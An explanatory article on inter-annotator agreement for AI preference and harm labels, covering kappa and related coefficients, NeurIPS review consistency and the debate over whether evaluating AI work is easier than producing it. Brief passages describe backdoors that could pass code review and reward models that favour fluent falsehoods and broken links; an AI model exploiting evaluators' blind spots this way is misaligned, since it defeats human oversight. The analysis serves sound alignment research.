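# Agreement between annotators on preference and harm labels as a measure of whether value judgments can be checked

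## Why would agreement between annotators show that a judgment can be checked?

Companies that build AI assistants train and test them on human judgments. A person reads a request and two candidate replies and picks the better one, or reads a reply and decides whether it is harmful. Researchers call these people annotators, and call those hired through an online labour platform crowdworkers. Two annotators often judge the same item differently, and developers commonly publish how often annotators agree. Some writers on AI safety take low agreement as a sign that value judgments cannot be checked in the way that a proof or a program can. Others take fairly high agreement as a sign that people can evaluate AI systems well enough to keep them under control. Both groups treat agreement as evidence that a judgment can be checked, but that inference is less secure than it seems.

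### From a choice to a trained model

In an invented case, a tenant asks an assistant how to recover a deposit that the landlord has kept. Response A tells the tenant in four sentences to write to the landlord, keep a copy, look up the state's deadline, and go to small claims court if it passes. Response B is three times as long, gives the deadline as 21 days, and includes a dead link to a page on a state housing site. An annotator reads both and picks B, and that choice is a preference label. If the tenant had asked how to frighten the landlord into paying, the company collecting the labels might have asked the annotator which response was more harmful, and the answer would have been a harm label.

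A single label has little effect, so companies collect them in bulk. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gathered about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons with its first model alone. Crowdworkers wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued the conversation, usually making about four such choices. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harm task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It discarded comparisons where the worker's preference was weakest and weighted the rest equally.

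The researchers then train a second model, the reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model"), to give every response a score. The gap between two scores is meant to predict the annotators' choice. If B scores higher than A by an amount Δ, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 0.8 gives about 69%. In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Whatever led annotators to prefer Response B, whether its length, the confident figure or the link, becomes more common in the assistant's answers. None of these steps requires anyone to check whether the deadline was 21 days.

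### The claim that evaluation is easier than generation

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good responses from bad ones, which may get harder as AI systems get better. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argued that people will remain able to do this for long enough. Leike then worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The argument rests on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and an employer can judge an employee's work in a fraction of the time it took to do. If the principle also holds for alignment research, people can hand much of that research to AI systems and spend their time evaluating the results.

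Other alignment writers have defended a bolder version, that the ability to judge outcomes will carry over to new situations better than the ability to bring them about, so alignment need not fall behind capability. They observe that a reward model is often a small component on top of a much larger model and still works well. They add that a system can safely treat an outcome as bad when unsure whether it is good, but has no such default when unsure how to act. Children, too, know what they want long before they can get it. The observation about reward models is weaker evidence than it seems. A small model that predicts labels well shows that the labels are easy to predict, but they would also be easy to predict if annotators habitually favoured long answers with links.

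Academic research is notoriously difficult to judge, which makes it an awkward case for the principle, and Leike uses agreement rates to examine it. When separate committees at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, judged the same papers, they reached the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time, and they agreed on 94% of the acceptances of the most highly rated papers. For comparison, OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another around 70–80% of the time. Leike estimates that writing such a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Leike considers 77% impressive given how little effort goes into the reviews, and would have counted agreement no better than chance as evidence against automating alignment research.

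If the verdicts were random, two committees would agree only as often as chance predicts, so agreement above that level means that something about the papers affects the verdicts. That could be sound results, but it could also be polish or a fashionable topic. Leike's conclusion is narrow enough to allow for this. He writes that the principle seems true at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

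Leike also lists cases where the principle may fail. Work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For instance, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and two reviewers who did not know this would agree to pass the code. Leike also leaves open whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the code is too dangerous to run. Rewriting it from scratch might then be less work than finding a hidden flaw.

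Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) relies on agreement even more directly. The "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Wei calls the first condition "objective truth" and explains it as "everyone agrees what good solutions are", which treats truth and agreement as the same property when they are different.

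In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish the two more sharply. They adopt Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. They then divide the fuzzy tasks into two kinds. Some are easy for people, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, which is fuzzy because nobody can spell out the criteria. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and these are the tasks that worry them. Leike, now at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he is more optimistic than ever about alignment overall, but that a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks brought little progress.

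### The case against easy verification

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle is appealing because people draw it from a biased sample of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth traces the intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Checking is easier than solving within NP because the class includes only problems that are easy to check, but outside it the order can reverse. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

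One reader replied that this hardly matters in practice, because a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The response in the same discussion was that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. This also applies to the NeurIPS figure, because two committees that miss the same error still count as agreeing.

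*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) compares Wentworth's views with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about verification. Wentworth suggests that anyone who researches an object in their house deeply will usually find that it is bad in some way the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Defenders of the principle answer that it is comparative, so a refrigerator's hidden faults count against the principle only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than spotting them. That seems right, and it means the example doesn't refute the principle as stated. But this defense is less help to someone who has to rely on the check, because a fault that buyers don't notice doesn't affect what they choose, and satisfied owners of a faulty product will agree with one another. Wentworth doesn't count such products, so how common they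 are remains a matter of impression.

### Four parts of checkability

Much of this dispute runs together things that can come apart. To call a judgment checkable, in the full sense in which a completed sudoku is checkable, is to make four claims:

- there is a right answer;
- some procedure finds it;
- the procedure is cheap enough to use;
- the result does not depend on who runs it.

Each of Wentworth's programs either stops or runs forever, so the question of which it does has a right answer, but no procedure finds that answer in every case. Wei's question about a novel diet of only bison and broccoli has a right answer and a procedure for finding it, but the procedure takes years. The effort needed to check an answer can also change while the question stays the same. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for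 code, once someone has prepared the key or the tests.

A harder example, from the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 essay, is a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write down a test for that. Even a purported proof would not help, because the shopper could not tell whether its assumptions described those values correctly. There may not be a single right answer, either.

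Agreement is direct evidence for only the last of the four claims, because when annotators choose alike, the result evidently does not depend much on which of them chose. It is indirect evidence for the other three, because people who can all find the right answer will tend to give the same one. But people who share a habit, a set of instructions or a blind spot will also tend to give the same answer, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two cases.

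### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward only replies that were honest as well as helpful, though it did not expect much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, which they call probably one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. A link either works or doesn't, and anyone can find out in seconds by clicking it. Bai and colleagues do not say how often two workers made this mistake on the same pair, but any such case would have counted as agreement.

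Errors of this kind can pass into the reward model. In one test, the researchers gave their model two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was fluent and detailed but wrongly stated that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. The correct figures are 538 and 270. The model scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic staff had written that answer by hand, and the model had trained only on machine-written text, which may explain part of the failure.

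High agreement between annotators does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose two annotators each pick the truly better response with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 82% when *p* = 0.9, and also when *p* = 0.1, where they are nearly always wrong. Annotators that bad are rare, and a more realistic problem is that errors are not independent. If 30 pairs in 100 contain a plausible falsehood that leads every annotator to pick the worse response, and every annotator gets the other 70 right, agreement is 100% and accuracy is 70%.

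Adding more judges does not solve this problem if they all go wrong in the same way. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that agreement among several AI models that label texts can be useful evidence without showing that the models are independent. Expertise does not always help either. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

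### Disagreeing about something checkable

Annotators can also disagree about a judgment that can be checked. Leike notes that nutritional supplements often do not contain the amount of active ingredient on the label. A laboratory can measure the amount, but most buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, so their judgments will differ. Training can make the same difference as equipment. Bowkis and colleagues, for example, propose experiments on tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a layperson cannot.

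Low agreement between annotators is partly a result of the tools they had. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observed that people are poor at finding bugs in code but can much more easily confirm a bug that someone points out to them. Two reviewers of the same program may therefore disagree because only one of them noticed the faulty line, and may agree once a tool has marked it for both. Leike's 2022 essay mentions an experiment in which people working with a model that wrote critiques found 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

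How much such help can do depends on what the annotators disagree about. In the tenant's deposit example, they can check the link by clicking it and the deadline by reading the statute. Two annotators who had made both checks could still choose differently, because neither check settles whether a worried tenant is better off with four sentences or twelve.

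## What does an agreement rate of 63% or 73% mean?

Anthropic found about 63% agreement on its early preference labels. OpenAI found 72.6% agreement among the people who labelled training data for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this rate quite high. Someone choosing between two responses by coin toss would agree with any other annotator 50% of the time, so both rates are closer to chance than they may look.

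Both are rates of raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the items on which all annotators agree, while other authors average over pairs of annotators. These methods can give very different rates. If three people choose between two labels by tossing coins, all three agree on 25% of items on average, but any two of them agree on 50%.

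### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for chance when two annotators label the same items. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement two annotators would reach if they assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

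If both annotators pick each response half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa reduces to 2p_o − 1. An agreement rate of 63% then gives a kappa of 0.26, and 72.6% gives 0.45. An even split is a reasonable assumption for preference labels because "A" and "B" refer only to a response's position on the screen. If the company shuffles the order, each should win about half the time.

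Other designs need other coefficients, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sets out when each one fits. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more annotators, provided every item has the same number of labels. It averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item (if four annotators split three to one, three of the six pairs agree, or 50%), then corrects for chance using the label frequencies of the whole group. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels, any number of annotators, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

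Gwet's AC1, and its version for ordered scales, AC2, calculate chance agreement differently from kappa and suit data in which one label dominates. Suppose there are two labels, and both annotators use one of them for a share *q* of the items. The agreement expected by chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)² under kappa and 2*q*(1 − *q*) under AC1. The two are equal when *q* is one half. When *q* is 2%, expected agreement is 96% under kappa and 4% under AC1.

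For numerical scores, the standard measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) split the variance in about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference into three parts. Differences between papers contributed 1.28, differences in how generous reviewers were contributed 0.24, and each reviewer's particular opinion of each paper contributed 1.27. The ICC for a single score is therefore 1.28/2.79, or 0.46, and rises to about 0.50 after adjusting for generosity. The average of several reviewers' scores has a higher ICC than a single score, so a published ICC means little unless readers know which of the two it describes.

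### Ties, near misses and rare labels

The same judgments can produce quite different agreement rates depending on whether ties are counted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbot answers, and let them call a tie. On the opening question of each conversation, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included (the match with Anthropic's figure is a coincidence) and 81% of the time with ties left out. Chance agreement rises from 33% with three options to 50% with two, but the agreement rate corrected for chance still goes up, from about 0.44 to 0.62. Leaving out ties removed 242 of the 721 comparisons. Judging by the published percentages, most of these were disagreements, since only one person had called a tie in around 176 of them and both had in around 66.

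Weighting disagreements by distance also changes the figure. When annotators can say that a response is slightly or significantly better, "slightly A" against "significantly A" is a smaller disagreement than "significantly A" against "significantly B". A quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a five-point scale a disagreement between neighbouring answers counts a sixteenth as much as one between opposite extremes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report weighted kappas for two preference datasets, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These aren't comparable with the 0.26 and 0.45 above, which treat all disagreements alike. Zhang and colleagues also put back samples that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out because annotators disagreed too much, so agreement calculated on the public version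 should be higher.

The rarity of a label matters most for harm labels. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 ordinary requests and each flags 20 as harmful, including 10 that both flag. They agree on 980 requests, so raw agreement is 98%. Kappa is only 0.49, because two people who each flagged 20 requests at random would agree about 96% of the time. AC1 is 0.98. Raw agreement and AC1 are high mainly because of the 970 requests that neither annotator flagged, which raise kappa very little. If the purpose is to catch harmful requests, kappa is more relevant, since each annotator missed half of the requests the other flagged.

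Kappa can also understate reliability. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had over 300 people judge which of several bars on a screen was longest. The researchers had set the lengths themselves, so they knew when two people agreed on a wrong answer and could estimate how much of the agreement was due to chance. They grouped the judgments into 384 sessions that differed in how evenly the answers were split. Kappa fell from 0.37 when the answers split evenly to 0.04 when they split 99 to 1, while raw agreement stayed at about 69% and the true reliability at about 0.55. Across all sessions, raw agreement tracked the true reliability best, and AC1 gave the closest estimate of it. Judging bars is very different from judging harm, and Zhao and colleagues call for more experiments to test the result.

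Numerical scores that bunch together cause a similar problem. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports human ratings of AI output on a scale from 0 to 10. For the coherence of the justifications, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance, although 92% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. Nearly all the justifications received similar scores, so there was little variation between them for annotators to agree on. Averaged over all the qualities in the study, alpha was 0.157 and AC2 was 0.764.

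### Why the thresholds are conventions

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch in 1977, and the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* reproduces it: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. On this scale, 63% agreement on a balanced two-way choice is fair and 72.6% is moderate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats kappas above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, so both rates would fall short. Zhao and colleagues mention that some authorities recommend benchmarks of 0.67 and 0.80. A balanced two-way choice would need raw agreement of about 84% to reach 0.67 and 90% to reach 0.80.

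None of these cut-offs follows from the mathematics, and Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used, which seems right. A kappa of 0.45 may be enough for a company that averages thousands of labels to see which of two models people prefer, but it would be poor grounds for banning someone over a particular message. The thresholds also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. On the Landis and Koch scale, the bunched ratings above show slight agreement by alpha but substantial agreement by AC2.

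### Are conference committees more consistent than labelers?

Correcting for chance removes the lead that Leike gives NeurIPS committees over OpenAI's labelers in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He ranks the committees' agreement (77% overall, 94% on the most highly rated papers) well above the labelers' 70–80%, but the 77% is already within the labelers' range. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so two committees would often agree by chance.

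The 77% matches the agreement rate in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The conference's chairs gave each of 882 papers to two separate committees and told neither about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, and accepted 22.7% on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would agree on 64.9% of them (1 − 2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the kappa is about 0.34. Cortes and Lawrence report that in a smaller version at the 2014 conference, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

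OpenAI's 70–80% agreement corresponds to kappas of 0.40 to 0.60 if the labelers had two options and chose each equally often. By this measure, the committees agreed less than the labelers did.

The 94% figure is weaker still. Leike doesn't explain it, but it closely matches the agreement rate if only papers picked for a talk or a spotlight count as accepted. One committee picked 29 such papers, the other picked 25, and they had 3 in common. They therefore differed on 48 of 882 papers and agreed on 94.6%. Random picking would have produced about 94.1%. Almost all of the agreement was on papers that neither committee picked. Of the spotlights that either committee chose, the other rejected more than half outright.

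Kappa's baseline suits the committees better than AC1's, because the conference accepts about the same share of papers each year and even a committee with no judgment would have to reject three in four. Kappa does have trouble with lopsided labels, and someone could defend Leike's ranking on that basis. AC1 gives the committees about 0.65 and leaves the labelers' score unchanged, which ranks the committees first.

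We can also compare the committees with the labelers without choosing a coefficient. In 2014 the two committees' average scores for each paper had a correlation of 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that both committees place a paper in the same half of the ranking is 1/2 + arcsin(0.55)/π, or about 69%. This is the committees' nearest equivalent to agreement on a balanced two-way choice, and it is just below the labelers' range.

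Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the chairs' figures count these as agreement. Without them, agreement falls to 73% and kappa to about 0.31, though most of the withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected twice anyway. Leike's argument holds only in part. A few hours of reviewing does produce verdicts that agree at a rate well above chance. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives the same result in terms more relevant to an author: about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

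### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate also implies how often annotators are right. Suppose that every pair has one better response, that every annotator picks it with the same probability *p* on every pair, and that they err independently. Their agreement is then *a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², as before. Doubling this and subtracting one gives 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)², so

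*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, in which annotators are usually wrong, and only outside knowledge can exclude it. If we exclude it, 63% agreement implies accuracy of about 76%, and 72.6% implies about 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two annotators disagree whenever either one alone makes a mistake. For the same reason, a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. In the 72.6% case, a model that always picked the better response would match an annotator about 84% of the time.

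Companies can get more accurate labels by taking a majority vote of three annotators. The majority is right when all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Voting raises an accuracy of 76% to about 85%, and 84% to about 93%.

These are best cases, because pairs are not all equally hard. If some pairs had an obvious answer that everyone got right, and the rest were so close that everyone guessed, about 45% of the pairs would have to be obvious to produce 72.6% agreement. Accuracy would then be 45% plus half of the remaining 55%, which is also about 72.6%. A majority vote of three annotators would not improve it, because the majority would still be right only half the time on the close pairs.

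| Raw agreement | Kappa, balanced labels | Accuracy if all pairs are equally hard | Majority of three, equally hard | Accuracy, one annotator or three, if pairs are obvious or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 76% | 85% | 63% |
| 72.6% | 0.45 | 84% | 93% | 73% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% | 96% | 80% |

If two equally good annotators err independently on each pair and never do worse than a coin toss, an annotator's true accuracy lies between the third column and the last. The bar experiment can be used to check this because it had right answers and its bars differed by one to eight pixels. In the sessions with two possible answers, people agreed 70.1% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' figures imply that both were wrong on 8.2% of items. Individual accuracy was therefore about 77%, compared with the 82% given by the formula.

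Annotators may also differ in skill. If one is right 90% of the time, 63% agreement implies that the other is right only 66% of the time. Shared errors, such as when every annotator believes the same false claim, are a bigger problem because they can lower accuracy without lowering agreement. The agreement rate then no longer sets even a lower limit on accuracy.

If there is no single right answer, the formula still works, but *p* no longer measures accuracy. Suppose that on every pair 76% of people prefer one response and 24% prefer the other, and that all of them would stand by their choice. Two people drawn at random will agree about 63% of the time, just as they would if everyone shared one standard and made mistakes on 24% of pairs. A majority of three will pick the more popular response about 85% of the time, though nobody in the minority has made an error. One round of labels isn't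 enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers have to go back to the same annotators.

The NeurIPS chairs asked senior reviewers about the disputed papers and heard back on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that some disputes were about how much a contribution was worth, while in others one committee had caught a problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

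## How often do annotators agree about helpfulness and harm?

In most published studies, two people who compare the same pair of AI responses choose the same one roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Much of that variation comes from how researchers count ties, whose labels they compare and which items they keep. Figures for harm labels are fewer and harder to interpret, because harmful content is rare in most samples and "harm" can mean several things.

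### The first published rates

OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate came from about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues chose through a screening test. They gave the contractors detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to explain OpenAI's fairly high rate. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% agreement between researchers in OpenAI's earlier study of text summaries.

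Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much more freedom, leaving them mostly to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues vetted the crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. The margin of error for that sample is about five percentage points. Bai and colleagues also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

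Unlike OpenAI's figure, the 63% measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who might want different things. A later study of the same data makes this a less likely explanation for the disagreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to 300 new crowdworkers, with three people judging each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 62% if both responses are equally popular. Crowdworkers therefore agreed with each other about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with crowdworkers. The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time. The conditions were slightly unusual because the text stayed blurred until the reader moved a mouse over it.

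Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, also re-examined the Anthropic data. They took 360 comparisons from the helpfulness part and 360 from the harm part, and recruited 33 graduate students in computer science. Two students judged each comparison after an hour of training. The deliberately vague instructions asked them to judge the "quality" of the responses without defining it, and let them say that they had no preference. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of the comparisons.

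### How 60% and 80% can both be correct

Dsouza and Kovatchev also report 81% agreement for the same labels. They count two students as agreeing if either had no preference, so only opposed choices count as disagreement. Agreement on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions that Zheng and colleagues used, was also 81%, but that figure leaves out ties.

The published percentages make it possible to apply each rule to both studies. The students made opposite choices on 19% of comparisons, and on another 22% exactly one student chose "no preference". A fifth of all labels were "no preference", so both students must have chosen it on about 9% of comparisons. This leaves about 50% on which both picked the same response. Excluding every comparison with a "no preference" label, agreement is 50 out of 69, or about 72%.

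| How ties count | Students, Anthropic data | MT-Bench, opening question |
|---|---|---|
| A tie agrees only with another tie | 59% | 63% |
| Comparisons with a tie are left out | 72% | 81% |
| A tie agrees with anything | 81% | 87% |

The choice of rule changes the agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points, while the two studies differ by at most nine under any one rule. All three rules are reasonable, but they measure different things. The first rate is how often two people give the same verdict, the second is how often they agree when both have a preference, and the third is how often they do not contradict each other. Comparing one study's third rate with another study's first is therefore a mistake.

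MT-Bench annotators still agreed more often under every rule, perhaps partly because the responses they compared differed more in quality. Zheng and colleagues used six models that ranged from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, to much weaker ones. Anthropic collected its first 86,000 comparisons with a single model, so both replies usually had similar strengths and faults. When GPT-4 was one of the judges, its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

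To test whether a different question would raise agreement, Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students score each response separately from 1 to 5, then used the scores to work out which response each student preferred. Agreement was 54%, and the weighted kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. Although overall agreement was similar, only about a quarter of the comparisons that produced the sharpest disagreements in one format also did so in the other. Disagreement between two annotators about an item is therefore weak evidence that the item itself is ambiguous.

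### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, collects preference labels without hiring anyone. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Each visitor votes on their own conversation, so there is normally no second vote to compare with the first.

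*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked its visitors' votes by having experts judge some of the same conversations. The experts agreed with the visitors between 73% and 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the models. Experts agreed with each other more often, and the paper attributes most of the difference to visitors' mistakes and to factual errors they overlooked. However, visitors know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, which any later judge has to guess.

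Ties also affected agreement in an earlier sample of about 3,000 votes, where Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the visitors 64% of the time with ties included and 87% without them.

### High agreement after filtering

The highest figures come from datasets whose makers remove disagreement before they measure agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, more than double the weighted kappa of 0.40 among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. The NVIDIA team used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required relevant degrees, work experience or language skills for the specialist tasks. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

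The team then dropped any comparison that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each of the others, they kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. They calculated kappa from the remaining labels.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset processed in nearly the same way and reports the kappa at each stage. It was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after keeping the three closest labels and removing the widest disagreements, and 0.878 after also dropping comparisons with an average preference of about zero. The HelpSteer3 paper compares its own 0.890 with the 0.878, but it keeps the near-zero comparisons, so 0.843 is the closer match. The raw 0.489 is the better guide to how often people agree.

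The procedure would produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three annotators each picked one of the six scores at random, the expected kappa would be zero. About 28% of comparisons would have three labels within two points of one another, and in most of these all three would favour the same response. If researchers kept only this 28%, the weighted kappa would rise to about 0.8. With five random annotators, the rule would discard nothing, because at least three of the five labels must favour the same response, and labels on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart.

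The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's annotators were not guessing, and the HelpSteer3 team also credits its recruitment and quality control. Filtering makes sense for training a reward model, which learns little from contradictory labels. But the filtered kappa of 0.890 measures the consistency of the labels that were kept, and it is almost no evidence of how often two people would agree on a new comparison. The filtered kappa is nearly the same for general requests (0.896) and code (0.897), but a filter this strong would hide most of any real difference between them.

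Other projects have raised agreement by less drastic means. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of comparisons with the sharpest disagreements, their kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review each annotation. Kappa would rise whether the reviewers corrected mistakes or moved unusual opinions toward the usual answer.

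### Responses that leave no room to disagree

Annotators can only disagree about the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, this difference will not show up in the labels.

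Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English responses fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four responses to a request, often none of them was traditional.

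Ordinary agreement rates may overstate how similar annotators' values are. When both responses come from models with the same defaults, annotators mostly judge accuracy, clarity and length, which people with very different values can agree on.

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset to bring out differences between people. It has 233,319 comparisons. The researchers produced most of the candidate responses by prompting a model to write several at once that reflected diverse values. They told annotators to rely only on personal opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might want. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Two people choosing at random among four responses would agree 25% of the time. Raw agreement on this dataset should therefore be lower than on ordinary pairs, even if the annotators are just as careful.

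### What a harm label refers to

A harm label can describe the request, the response, or both, and annotators may separately record whether the assistant refused. It helps to keep these judgments separate. In one conversation that Dsouza and Kovatchev reprint from Anthropic's data, a user asks how to steal a car and persists after the assistant objects. Both candidate replies decline to help. One suggests using a ride-hailing app instead, and the other repeats that theft is illegal. The request is harmful but neither reply is, so an annotator who has to pick the more harmful reply has little basis for choosing.

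In the other conversation, a user asks how much shrimp someone with a shellfish allergy can have, and whether three would be fine. The reply advises against it but adds that serious consequences are very unlikely. The request is innocent but the response is dangerous, so an annotator who labels requests would mark the conversation safe, while one who labels responses should mark it harmful. Their labels would differ even if they agreed about the facts and about what counts as harm.

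Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first had labelers mark whether a response was "potentially harmful", but stopped because the answer required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic passage is harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity detector. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contains violent content, denigrates a protected class or gives harmful advice. These leave less to interpret, but most of these problems were too rare in OpenAI's data to show reliable differences between models.

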